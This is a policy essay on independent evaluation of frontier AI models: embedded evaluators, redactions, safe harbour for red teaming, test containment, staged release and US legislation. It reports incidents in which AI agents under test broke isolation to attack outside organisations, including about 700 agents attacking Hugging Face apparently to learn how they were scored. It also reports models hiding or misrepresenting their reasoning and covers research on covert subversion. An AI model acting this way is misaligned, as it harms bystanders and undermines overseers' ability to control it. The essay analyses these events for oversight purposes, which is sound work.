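Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

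A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a narrower task. Apollo Research and METR study how models behave in training and internal use. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, checks the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyses the inside of the network.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
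|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto, but redactions in set categories |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of checkpoints and records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
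| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture bad behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models | Redactions, and nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The network's internals during training | Its own analysis tools | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

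OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the arrangements, but calls them a retreat from employee-level access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it hopes for broader access in early 2027.

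Access alone doesn't guarantee a good study. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### Who chooses the questions

Anthropic's arrangement leaves the subject of study broad. OpenAI and each assessor agree on the subject beforehand, and the assessor has some freedom after that. For example, METR's assessment covers only the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see where the investigation stopped.

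Narrow questions are easier to answer. Apollo Research will check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't tried it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building whole assessments around safety claims like these, which the developer makes and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute. The approach borrows from auditing in other dangerous industries, and it prevents a company from switching to a vaguer claim after the evidence is in.

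In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that the field is ready for audits. She points out that companies don't yet make standard claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that no one has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores may show only that the model learned to do well on the tests during training. If she is right, evaluators should spend much of their time publishing evidence and debating methods, because a certificate would suggest more certainty than anyone has.

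Fixed questions are especially poor at finding undetected capabilities, because nobody can list a skill they haven't thought of. Most of the work at OpenAI also concerns propensities, such as deception and sabotage, and a model could do well on all those tests while having a dangerous skill that nobody looked for. It would be sensible to reserve part of every embedded assessment, perhaps a fifth of the staff time, for investigating whatever the evaluators find odd once they are inside.

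### Who can redact or delay

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it has set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The wording of such a clause matters a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that progress there had about doubled, appeared three weeks after that announcement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR had started the work in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, which may explain the difference.

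Anthropic's reason is respectable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help a rival with weaker safeguards. But readers have to trust METR's judgement where they would normally check the evidence. It helps that METR lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR has also worked out how to report on redactions in general. In a March review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions, including how extensive they were and whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons.

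Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI won't let it publish any results about that model. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked on released models but failed on the internal one, the committee would know without the public being told. If Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks come from internal use, the unpublished results could be among the most important.

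Apollo Research can publish something it learned in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI block a true statement that Apollo cannot establish any other way. Apollo can still say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

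Delaying publication of a finding is easier to defend than deleting it, provided the delay has a limit. A developer needs time to fix a flaw before criminals read about it. In software security, Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details, and a similar deadline would suit many findings about AI models. It would be much less suitable for a finding about slow progress on safety, because attackers could not exploit it.

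### Who pays

METR takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. It does accept large amounts of free computing from developers, which it uses for its evaluations and research. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which covers computing, equipment and office space but not wages.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that one contract would hardly make it dependent. However, it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's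 own business.

Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz thinks its task looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since the main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. He cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but most auditors have never discussed being acquired by the company they audit.

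Social ties, as well as money, can bias evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

The complaint about staff numbers is fair. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Money could fix this, and METR's *Updates* mentions commitments of around $71 million in six months. The social ties are harder to judge. In 2026, METR's staff stress-tested the internal monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI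 and publicly reported finding several new vulnerabilities, so they are willing to report problems. But a company usually welcomes a list of vulnerabilities it can fix. It would be harder to report that a company should stop a profitable training run, and METR hasn't yet had to do that publicly.

Gyges is most persuasive about access, because a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. Until a law or a binding contract gives evaluators the same protection, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, no matter who pays them.

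### Legal protection for independent research

Independent researchers with ordinary accounts can test much more than a few embedded evaluators can, but they take a legal risk. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, and a researcher testing them looks a lot like someone trying to misuse the model. The developer may close her account, and she may also fear a lawsuit.

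*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes legal and technical protections for researchers. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who meet certain conditions, and red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Developers would promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows their rules for disclosing flaws. They would also protect researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for researchers in advance or by giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Some companies already run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute, partly because the company chooses who gets in.

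*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, goes further. It calls for researchers to report flaws in a standard form, for developers to run broad programmes for receiving the reports, and for a shared system that passes each report to everyone the flaw may affect. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a report to a single developer can leave the others exposed.

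Software security offers a precedent for protecting people who study AI systems. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety research from a law against bypassing digital locks, because it found that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of accounts. This suggests that protecting researchers' accounts may matter at least as much as protecting them in court.

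Developers worry that someone who wants to build a weapon will pose as a researcher. The usual reply is that a safe harbour doesn't excuse crimes and protects only people who follow its rules, such as reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it. This reply is convincing for most flaws, but less so for something like instructions for making a pathogen, where the damage may be done as soon as the model answers. For subjects like that, developers would do better to vet researchers in advance than to judge their motives afterwards.

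Companies also worry about trade secrets, but a safe harbour for people with public accounts would reveal little that a customer couldn't see. The concern is much more serious for weights and training records, because an evaluator who holds them becomes a target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had systematically probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it counted both as near misses. OpenAI keeps the material on its own premises and requires evaluators to work there. That protects the secrets reasonably well, but it means the evaluators have to use equipment that the company controls.

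Legal protection mostly helps people find undetected capabilities. It doesn't give them access to the training records, so a researcher who finds a new capability still has to ask the developer whether anyone intended it.

### Tests that got out of hand

Testers look for the worst a model can do, so they often weaken its safeguards and push it to perform as well as it can. Testing a dangerous skill can therefore be riskier than ordinary use. In several cases in 2026, agents under test reached outside organisations without permission.

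The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. OpenAI let METR investigate, and METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored, and less by stealing the answers.

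If METR is right about the motive, the agents attacked Hugging Face to improve their scores, not to harm the company. That is only mildly reassuring, because such agents are dangerous to anyone whose computers might help them score higher, and the evaluation's designers couldn't have listed all of those people beforehand. The designers set out to measure a capability but ended up learning about the agents' propensity to attack outsiders' computers.

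Other developers have had similar trouble. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google confirmed this publicly nearly two months later. Anthropic published a report on incidents of its own. Fischer and Presta also describe an OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. They note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, so the known damage has been fairly small. The people testing Gemini didn't work for Google, which matters here because giving outsiders more access will also give more people the chance to cause an accident. METR has checked its own evaluations and said in August that it had no evidence of agents hacking anyone during them.

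The obvious precaution is to disconnect tests from the live internet. TechCrunch reported in October that Anthropic was doing this with its internal evaluations. Disconnection removes most of the danger to bystanders if the isolation holds, though the agents in the Hugging Face case were also supposed to be isolated. It also makes the test less realistic, so the agent is more likely to recognise that it is being tested and may lack tools it would have in real use.

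### Whether dangerous tests need prior review

At present an AI developer can usually run a dangerous test without asking anyone outside the company, whereas scientists in some other fields need outside permission. The two obvious models for an AI rule protect different people.

Ethics boards protect the people being studied. Congress required them for federally funded research in 1974, after the press revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. An American board has at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It checks that the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and that participants give informed consent.

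Biosafety committees mainly protect laboratory workers and the public from anything that might escape the laboratory. Under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, a committee reviews work with engineered genetic material and decides how securely the laboratory must contain it. At least two members must come from outside the institution. Riskier experiments need approval before they begin, some need only a notice when they begin, and many of the safest are exempt.

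The biosafety model fits much better, because Hugging Face was a bystander and nobody could have asked for its consent to an attack nobody had planned. But the biosafety model has one serious weakness when applied to AI. Biologists usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before they choose the containment, whereas testers often run an evaluation to find out how dangerous an AI model is. Testers could assume the worst plausible result at first and relax the restrictions as results come in, much as a laboratory can handle an unknown sample with extra care until it identifies it.

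Review of the July evaluation would have helped only if somebody had first tried to break the agents' isolation, which takes engineers and time. A committee might have asked good questions about what the agents could reach if the isolation failed, who was watching them, and how quickly that person could stop all of them at once. But if it had only read a plan saying that the agents were isolated, it would probably have approved the test.

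The case against prior review is that it would delay tests and lead testers to run fewer of them. Medical researchers have often faced such delays. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) submitted one low-risk observational study to the ethics boards of 43 American veterans' clinics. One board exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too dangerous. The process took thousands of hours of staff time. An evaluator with a few weeks of access to a model can't wait for a committee to decide.

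Fewer tests would mean more undetected capabilities. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 dangerous tests a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape and a 1 in 200 chance of revealing a danger that no other test would find. Review halves the chance of an escape, but the paperwork leads staff to abandon a fifth of the tests. On average, the developer then has 0.4 escapes a year instead of one, but misses one danger it would have found. Review is worthwhile in this case only if an escape is at least 1.7 times as bad as a missed danger. If staff abandon only one test in fifty, review prevents about 0.5 escapes a year and leads the developer to miss 0.1 dangers, so it is worthwhile unless a missed danger is more than five times as bad as an escape. Real figures would be different, but the result depends heavily on how many tests the paperwork discourages.

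Review can also discourage study of a risky activity without restricting the activity. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped intensive-care units in Michigan adopt a simple checklist that greatly reduced infections. In 2007 federal officials objected that the project lacked proper ethics approval, and the researchers stopped collecting data until the officials relented early the next year. Any hospital could have used the checklist without asking an ethics board, as long as nobody studied the results. An AI rule that covered only tests would have the same flaw, since an agent with strong hacking skills and an internet connection is just as dangerous when doing a customer's work as during a test.

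These objections are strong against reviewing every test, but much weaker against reviewing a few. A sensible rule would require approval only when testers give agents a dangerous skill to exercise, weaken their safeguards and leave some route to the outside world. A developer could avoid the wait by closing the route. Tests on a properly sealed network would need only a notice, and ordinary questions to a chatbot would need neither notice nor approval. Small evaluators could share a committee, since few of them could staff their own. The committee should have a deadline of perhaps five working days. If it missed the deadline, the testers could go ahead on a sealed network while they waited for permission to connect it.

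## Decisions about training, internal use and release

A company developing a frontier model first decides whether to train it, and later whether its own staff may use it and whether to release it to anyone else. Each decision puts different people at risk, and some are much easier to reverse than others, but most public argument considers only whether to release the model.

### Who is at risk, and what a company can undo

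| Decision | Who is at risk | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model | Outsiders, if the model gets out of its training environment or thieves copy it | It can stop the run and delete the model, but rivals may already have learned that the method works |
| Using it inside the company | Staff, customers whose data the company holds, and anyone whose computers an agent can reach | It can switch the model off, but not take back what agents have done |
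| Giving access to selected users | The same people, and anyone a careless partner might harm | It can close the accounts |
| Selling access to everyone | Anyone whom any user might harm | It can close the accounts, but users keep whatever the model gave them |
| Publishing the weights | Anyone | Almost nothing, because it can't recall the copies |

A government can quickly end an ordinary commercial release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the public lost access to them, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. If Anthropic had published the weights, people who had downloaded them could have kept using the models.

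This difference is a reason to delay publishing weights even when the model is probably harmless. Suppose a company can publish today or sell access for a year first, and publishing today would give users an extra $20 million of benefit. There is a 2% chance that the model has an undetected dangerous skill, which would do $3 billion of damage if the weights were public but $500 million if the company could withdraw the model once somebody noticed. The expected damage is $60 million if the company publishes today and $10 million if it waits. After subtracting the lost benefit, waiting is better by $30 million, provided a year of use is long enough for someone to find the skill.

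Training a model can be risky even before anyone outside the company uses it. A model in reinforcement learning may already be acting with tools, and thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. A company that has spent heavily on a training run will also find it hard to leave the result unused. Anthropic treats training as a decision in its own right, at least on paper. The System Card for Claude Mythos Preview says in a footnote that Anthropic's risk assessments also inform whether to continue training a model.

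### How Anthropic decided about Mythos Preview

According to the System Card, early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic was concerned that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. An early version passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

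Anthropic's tests also showed the leap in hacking ability, and the company concluded that general access could speed up attacks as well as defence. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, it announced the model and offered access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software. Its terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

The 24-hour review checked whether the model would misbehave on Anthropic's computers, but the company withheld the model from release mainly because of what other people might do with it. Passing the review was therefore no evidence that the model was safe to sell. The review also missed the most concerning behaviour of the kind it was meant to detect.

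Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and the System Card says in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic assessed four risks:

- For known chemical and biological weapons, it judged the risk very low but not negligible, given its safeguards.
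- For new chemical and biological weapons, it judged the risk low, with substantial uncertainty, even if everyone had access.
- For misaligned models, it judged the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models.
- For automated research, it concluded that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

The list doesn't include hacking by users, so a company that followed only this policy could have sold Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with regulations, which defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A large cyberattack could reach that level, but Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for withholding the model from the public.

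Anthropic therefore withheld the model on its own judgement. That was probably the right decision, but the policy would have allowed the company to release the model, and it doesn't require the company to make the same choice next time.

### What capability thresholds miss

A capability threshold is the level of a specific capability at which a developer must add safeguards. A model meets one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview meets this threshold, and applied strong safeguards anyway, including filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen.

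Thresholds let a company commit itself before it knows how much money its next model will make, and they let outsiders check later whether it kept its word. But a threshold only works for a danger that someone has put on the list. A policy can evidently leave out a danger that everyone in the field knows about, as well as one that nobody has imagined. In the case of Mythos Preview, the missing danger was hacking, which was familiar and which Anthropic was already testing for.

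The wording of a threshold also causes problems. Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" skilled teams make new weapons far deadlier than past ones. The company concedes that, on a very literal reading, many models already do this because they make experts more productive in general. It interprets the threshold as requiring help more like constant access to a world-leading expert, and expects to rewrite the text. That interpretation is reasonable, but the company is interpreting its own rule after seeing the test results.

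Mythos Preview also scored near the maximum on many of the tests that Anthropic could grade objectively. This left Anthropic with performance trends, which it calls highly noisy, and staff opinions, which it calls inherently subjective. Version 3 of its policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment can cover a danger missing from the list. However, outsiders will find it much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to assess risk than a promise to act when a model reaches a stated level.

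### Triggers for surprise

A policy can also include a trigger that isn't tied to a specific danger. Anthropic's policy already has one. If Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. Mythos Preview met that condition. But the clause requires only a discussion, and Anthropic judges what counts as significant.

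A stronger trigger could use forecasts. Before training, the developer would give an outside body the range of scores it expects on a broad set of tests. Any score above the range would delay release until somebody had investigated. The range would have to be fairly wide to limit false alarms. With 40 independent tests, and a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding the range on each even when the forecasts are sound, about 64% of models would set off at least one false alarm. A wider range that reduced the chance on each test to 1 in 1,000 would lower that figure to about 4%.

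A developer could avoid the trigger by forecasting very high scores. Requiring developers to prepare for whatever they forecast would fix this. A company that expects expert-level hacking, for example, would need to have the safeguards ready before training ends.

Forecasts can't help with a skill that has no test, so discovering the skill must also be a trigger. If an employee, evaluator or customer found a dangerous skill that the company's risk assessment didn't cover, the company would have to stop widening access until it had assessed the skill. The engineer at the translation firm would set off this trigger, even though no threshold in the firm's policy would have covered power stations. Customers would also send in many baseless reports, so the company would need a quick way to dismiss them and a record of those it dismissed.

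A July bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, uses a broad definition instead. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). This would cover an unexpected capability in almost any field. It might also cover nearly every capable model, because "could be modified" sets no limit on the effort required. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would write the tests used to apply the definition and reassess them periodically. The bill would therefore still rely on named tests, but the board could revise them more quickly than Congress can amend a law.

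### Staged release

Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders is a staged release, in which a developer gives a model first to chosen users and later, if at all, to everyone. The main argument for it is that defenders need more time than attackers, because a software maker has to write a fix, test it and get customers to install it, while an attacker needs only one working exploit.

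Staged release gives defenders only a short head start. Mythos Preview led the trend on Epoch AI's index by about seven months. If rivals catch up in that time, and a software maker takes two months to fix its flaws and its customers take another three to install the fixes, that leaves only two months to spare. A hospital that never updates its software gains nothing. Staged release works better against hacking than against some other dangers. Early access to a model that could design a pathogen would help defenders much less, since a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

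The main objection to selective early access is that a private company decides who gets protection. Suppose two firms sell hospital software, and the developer gives early access to only one. That firm repairs its product while its rival's stays open to attack. The developer has favoured one competitor in a market it may know little about, and doesn't have to explain why. The developer also has access to the model throughout, so at each stage it is more capable than everyone it has excluded.

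Letting the government choose the users doesn't remove this problem. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, an administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee the latest models before an election and deny them to the Democratic National Committee, though it doesn't claim this has happened. Voters can hold a government to account for such choices only if they hear about them.

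Staged release is still a good choice for a model like Mythos Preview, but the developer or the government should publish the criteria for choosing users, set a date for reconsidering the restriction, and reserve some places for small organisations that can't lobby for them. Whoever chooses the users should also have to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

### The order of 2 June

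President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for the government to examine an AI model before it moves to its next stage. The White House had postponed a signing planned for May because of worries about American competitiveness. The final order cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

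Taft, a law firm, describes this as a review before public release. But under the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no period between the partners' access and the public's.

The government also helps to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The order directs agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to suitable tools, which may include these models. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

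If the order had been in force that spring and Anthropic had taken part, the government could have had Mythos Preview from 8 March, 30 days before the partners did. Anthropic staff would already have been using an early version for 12 days by then, and the order doesn't apply to internal use. Its threshold also concerns only hacking, the danger that had just caused surprise, so an unexpected ability in biology wouldn't bring a model under the order.

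### Voluntary in name

The voluntary system soon looked compulsory. The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the order and required US approval for foreign nationals to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the controls an unprecedented use of export law that raises legal questions. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

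People with quite different politics drew the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argues that the order really created an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress calls it "de facto licensing". The administration finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces aren't independent.

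Critics object on several grounds.

- The legal basis is doubtful. Just Security, an online law journal, says the president couldn't lawfully create mandatory licensing without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. The administration relied on export law for Anthropic's models, but that law was written for transfers of technology.
- The government may lack the knowledge to decide. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, said it had hired none of the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system".
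- Restrictions may help China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

The objection about China is stronger against export controls than against short delays. A delay of about twelve days, like the one for GPT-5.6, is unlikely to decide a technological race. But a foreign bank that could lose its model overnight because of export controls has a good reason to look for a supplier elsewhere.

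The Center for American Progress accepts that the government's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to require disclosure, let companies challenge restrictions in court and perhaps keep the right to overrule the president. Those safeguards would do more to prevent favouritism than calling the system voluntary.

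### Bills for a compulsory gate

Warner's July bill would require developers to let the government test their models before public release, but it wouldn't let the government block a release. King & Spalding says the director of the National Security Agency would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions". This would give the government information quickly without requiring a licensing office. But the developer could still release a model even if the tests showed that it could disable power stations.

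A separate bill would have created an AI Safety Board with a 45-day review. Opponents blocked it in the Senate on 29 September. An extra 15 days would give testers time for longer runs, but a fixed period doesn't suit every model. Testing a small update may take a weekend, while testers could still be finding new skills in a model like Mythos Preview after 45 days.

Three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. Most public information about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that companies would owe a duty of care,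 meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and that the commerce secretary could ask for proof that they were doing so. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the senators had published no text by 14 September and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

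Asking the company for proof is a good idea, because the company knows the most about the model. A right to go to court also guards against a president who punishes one developer and favours another. But judges are slow and seldom know much about AI. If the government must prove to them that a poorly understood model is dangerous, it will often lose, because nobody can yet explain the model. A better rule would let a block take effect at once and expire after perhaps 60 days unless the government has shown a judge good evidence of danger.

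Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

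A short list makes it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons and easier for companies to plan. But it has the same weakness as a company's own thresholds, because the government has no power to act on an unexpected danger that isn't on the list. The word "imminent" is also a problem. The $5 billion blackout that the translation model might have caused is large enough to count, but a court might well decide that a 1% chance of it isn't imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals that the company had advocated openly since June.

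By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. One was the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had first published as an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

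| Proposal | Who would examine the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| June order | The government, if the developer agrees | Help choose the first outside users |
| Warner's July bill | The government, before public release | Share guidance |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute in September | Block certain models, subject to the courts |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Block models that pose a listed, imminent risk |
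| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that a release would need |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Set standards, block releases and limit the pace of development |

Requiring approval for every advanced model, as the MONITOR Act would, puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, especially when the regulator is slow. A power to block causes less delay, but it works only if the regulator notices the danger in time. Since the hard cases are those that nobody foresaw, it is probably better to make testing compulsory for every frontier model and require approval only after a trigger for unexpected capabilities is met.

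### Use behind closed doors

A safety requirement that applies only to release gives a company a reason to keep its best model for internal use. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. They said the strongest models had been hard or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

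Mills's sources were anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people can't show what most of the staff think. But other evidence supports the claim that the unreleased models are powerful and hard to control. An Anthropic mathematician used one to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

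That attack on a bystander is the clearest reason not to treat internal use as a private matter. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories ask in their September letter to the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

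Internal-only use would also concentrate power. Mills describes an option in which the strongest models stay inside the top companies, and outsiders get products for business, science or mathematics that rely on those models. A drug company would then buy results from a developer that could use the same model to compete with it. The developer would also decide which research questions got the most capable help.

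The main argument against regulating internal use is that a company has to run a model to find out what it can do. A developer makes many versions during training, and requiring permission to run each one would also stop most safety tests. The rule could exempt tests on a sealed network and apply when agents begin ordinary work with access to the internet, the company's code or customers' data. Hashim and colleagues mention tests before internal use for only one of the three December proposals, the SAFE AI Act.

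Even a compulsory test before internal use might catch little if it were as short as Anthropic's. Suppose a model does something seriously reckless once in 50,000 hours of work. A one-day review with 100 copies covers 2,400 hours, so the chance of observing such an incident is about 5%. If the company then runs 10,000 copies, they work 240,000 hours a day, and it should expect about five incidents on the first day. A sensible developer would use staged release inside the company too, increasing the number of copies in steps and monitoring them closely at each step.

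### Limits on the pace of development

Some people at the leading companies want to limit how fast anyone develops stronger models. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", and quoted an essay by Dario Amodei about pacing frontier development. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits, and Sam Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. Anthropic had already written in the System Card in April that it was alarmed to see the world heading quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

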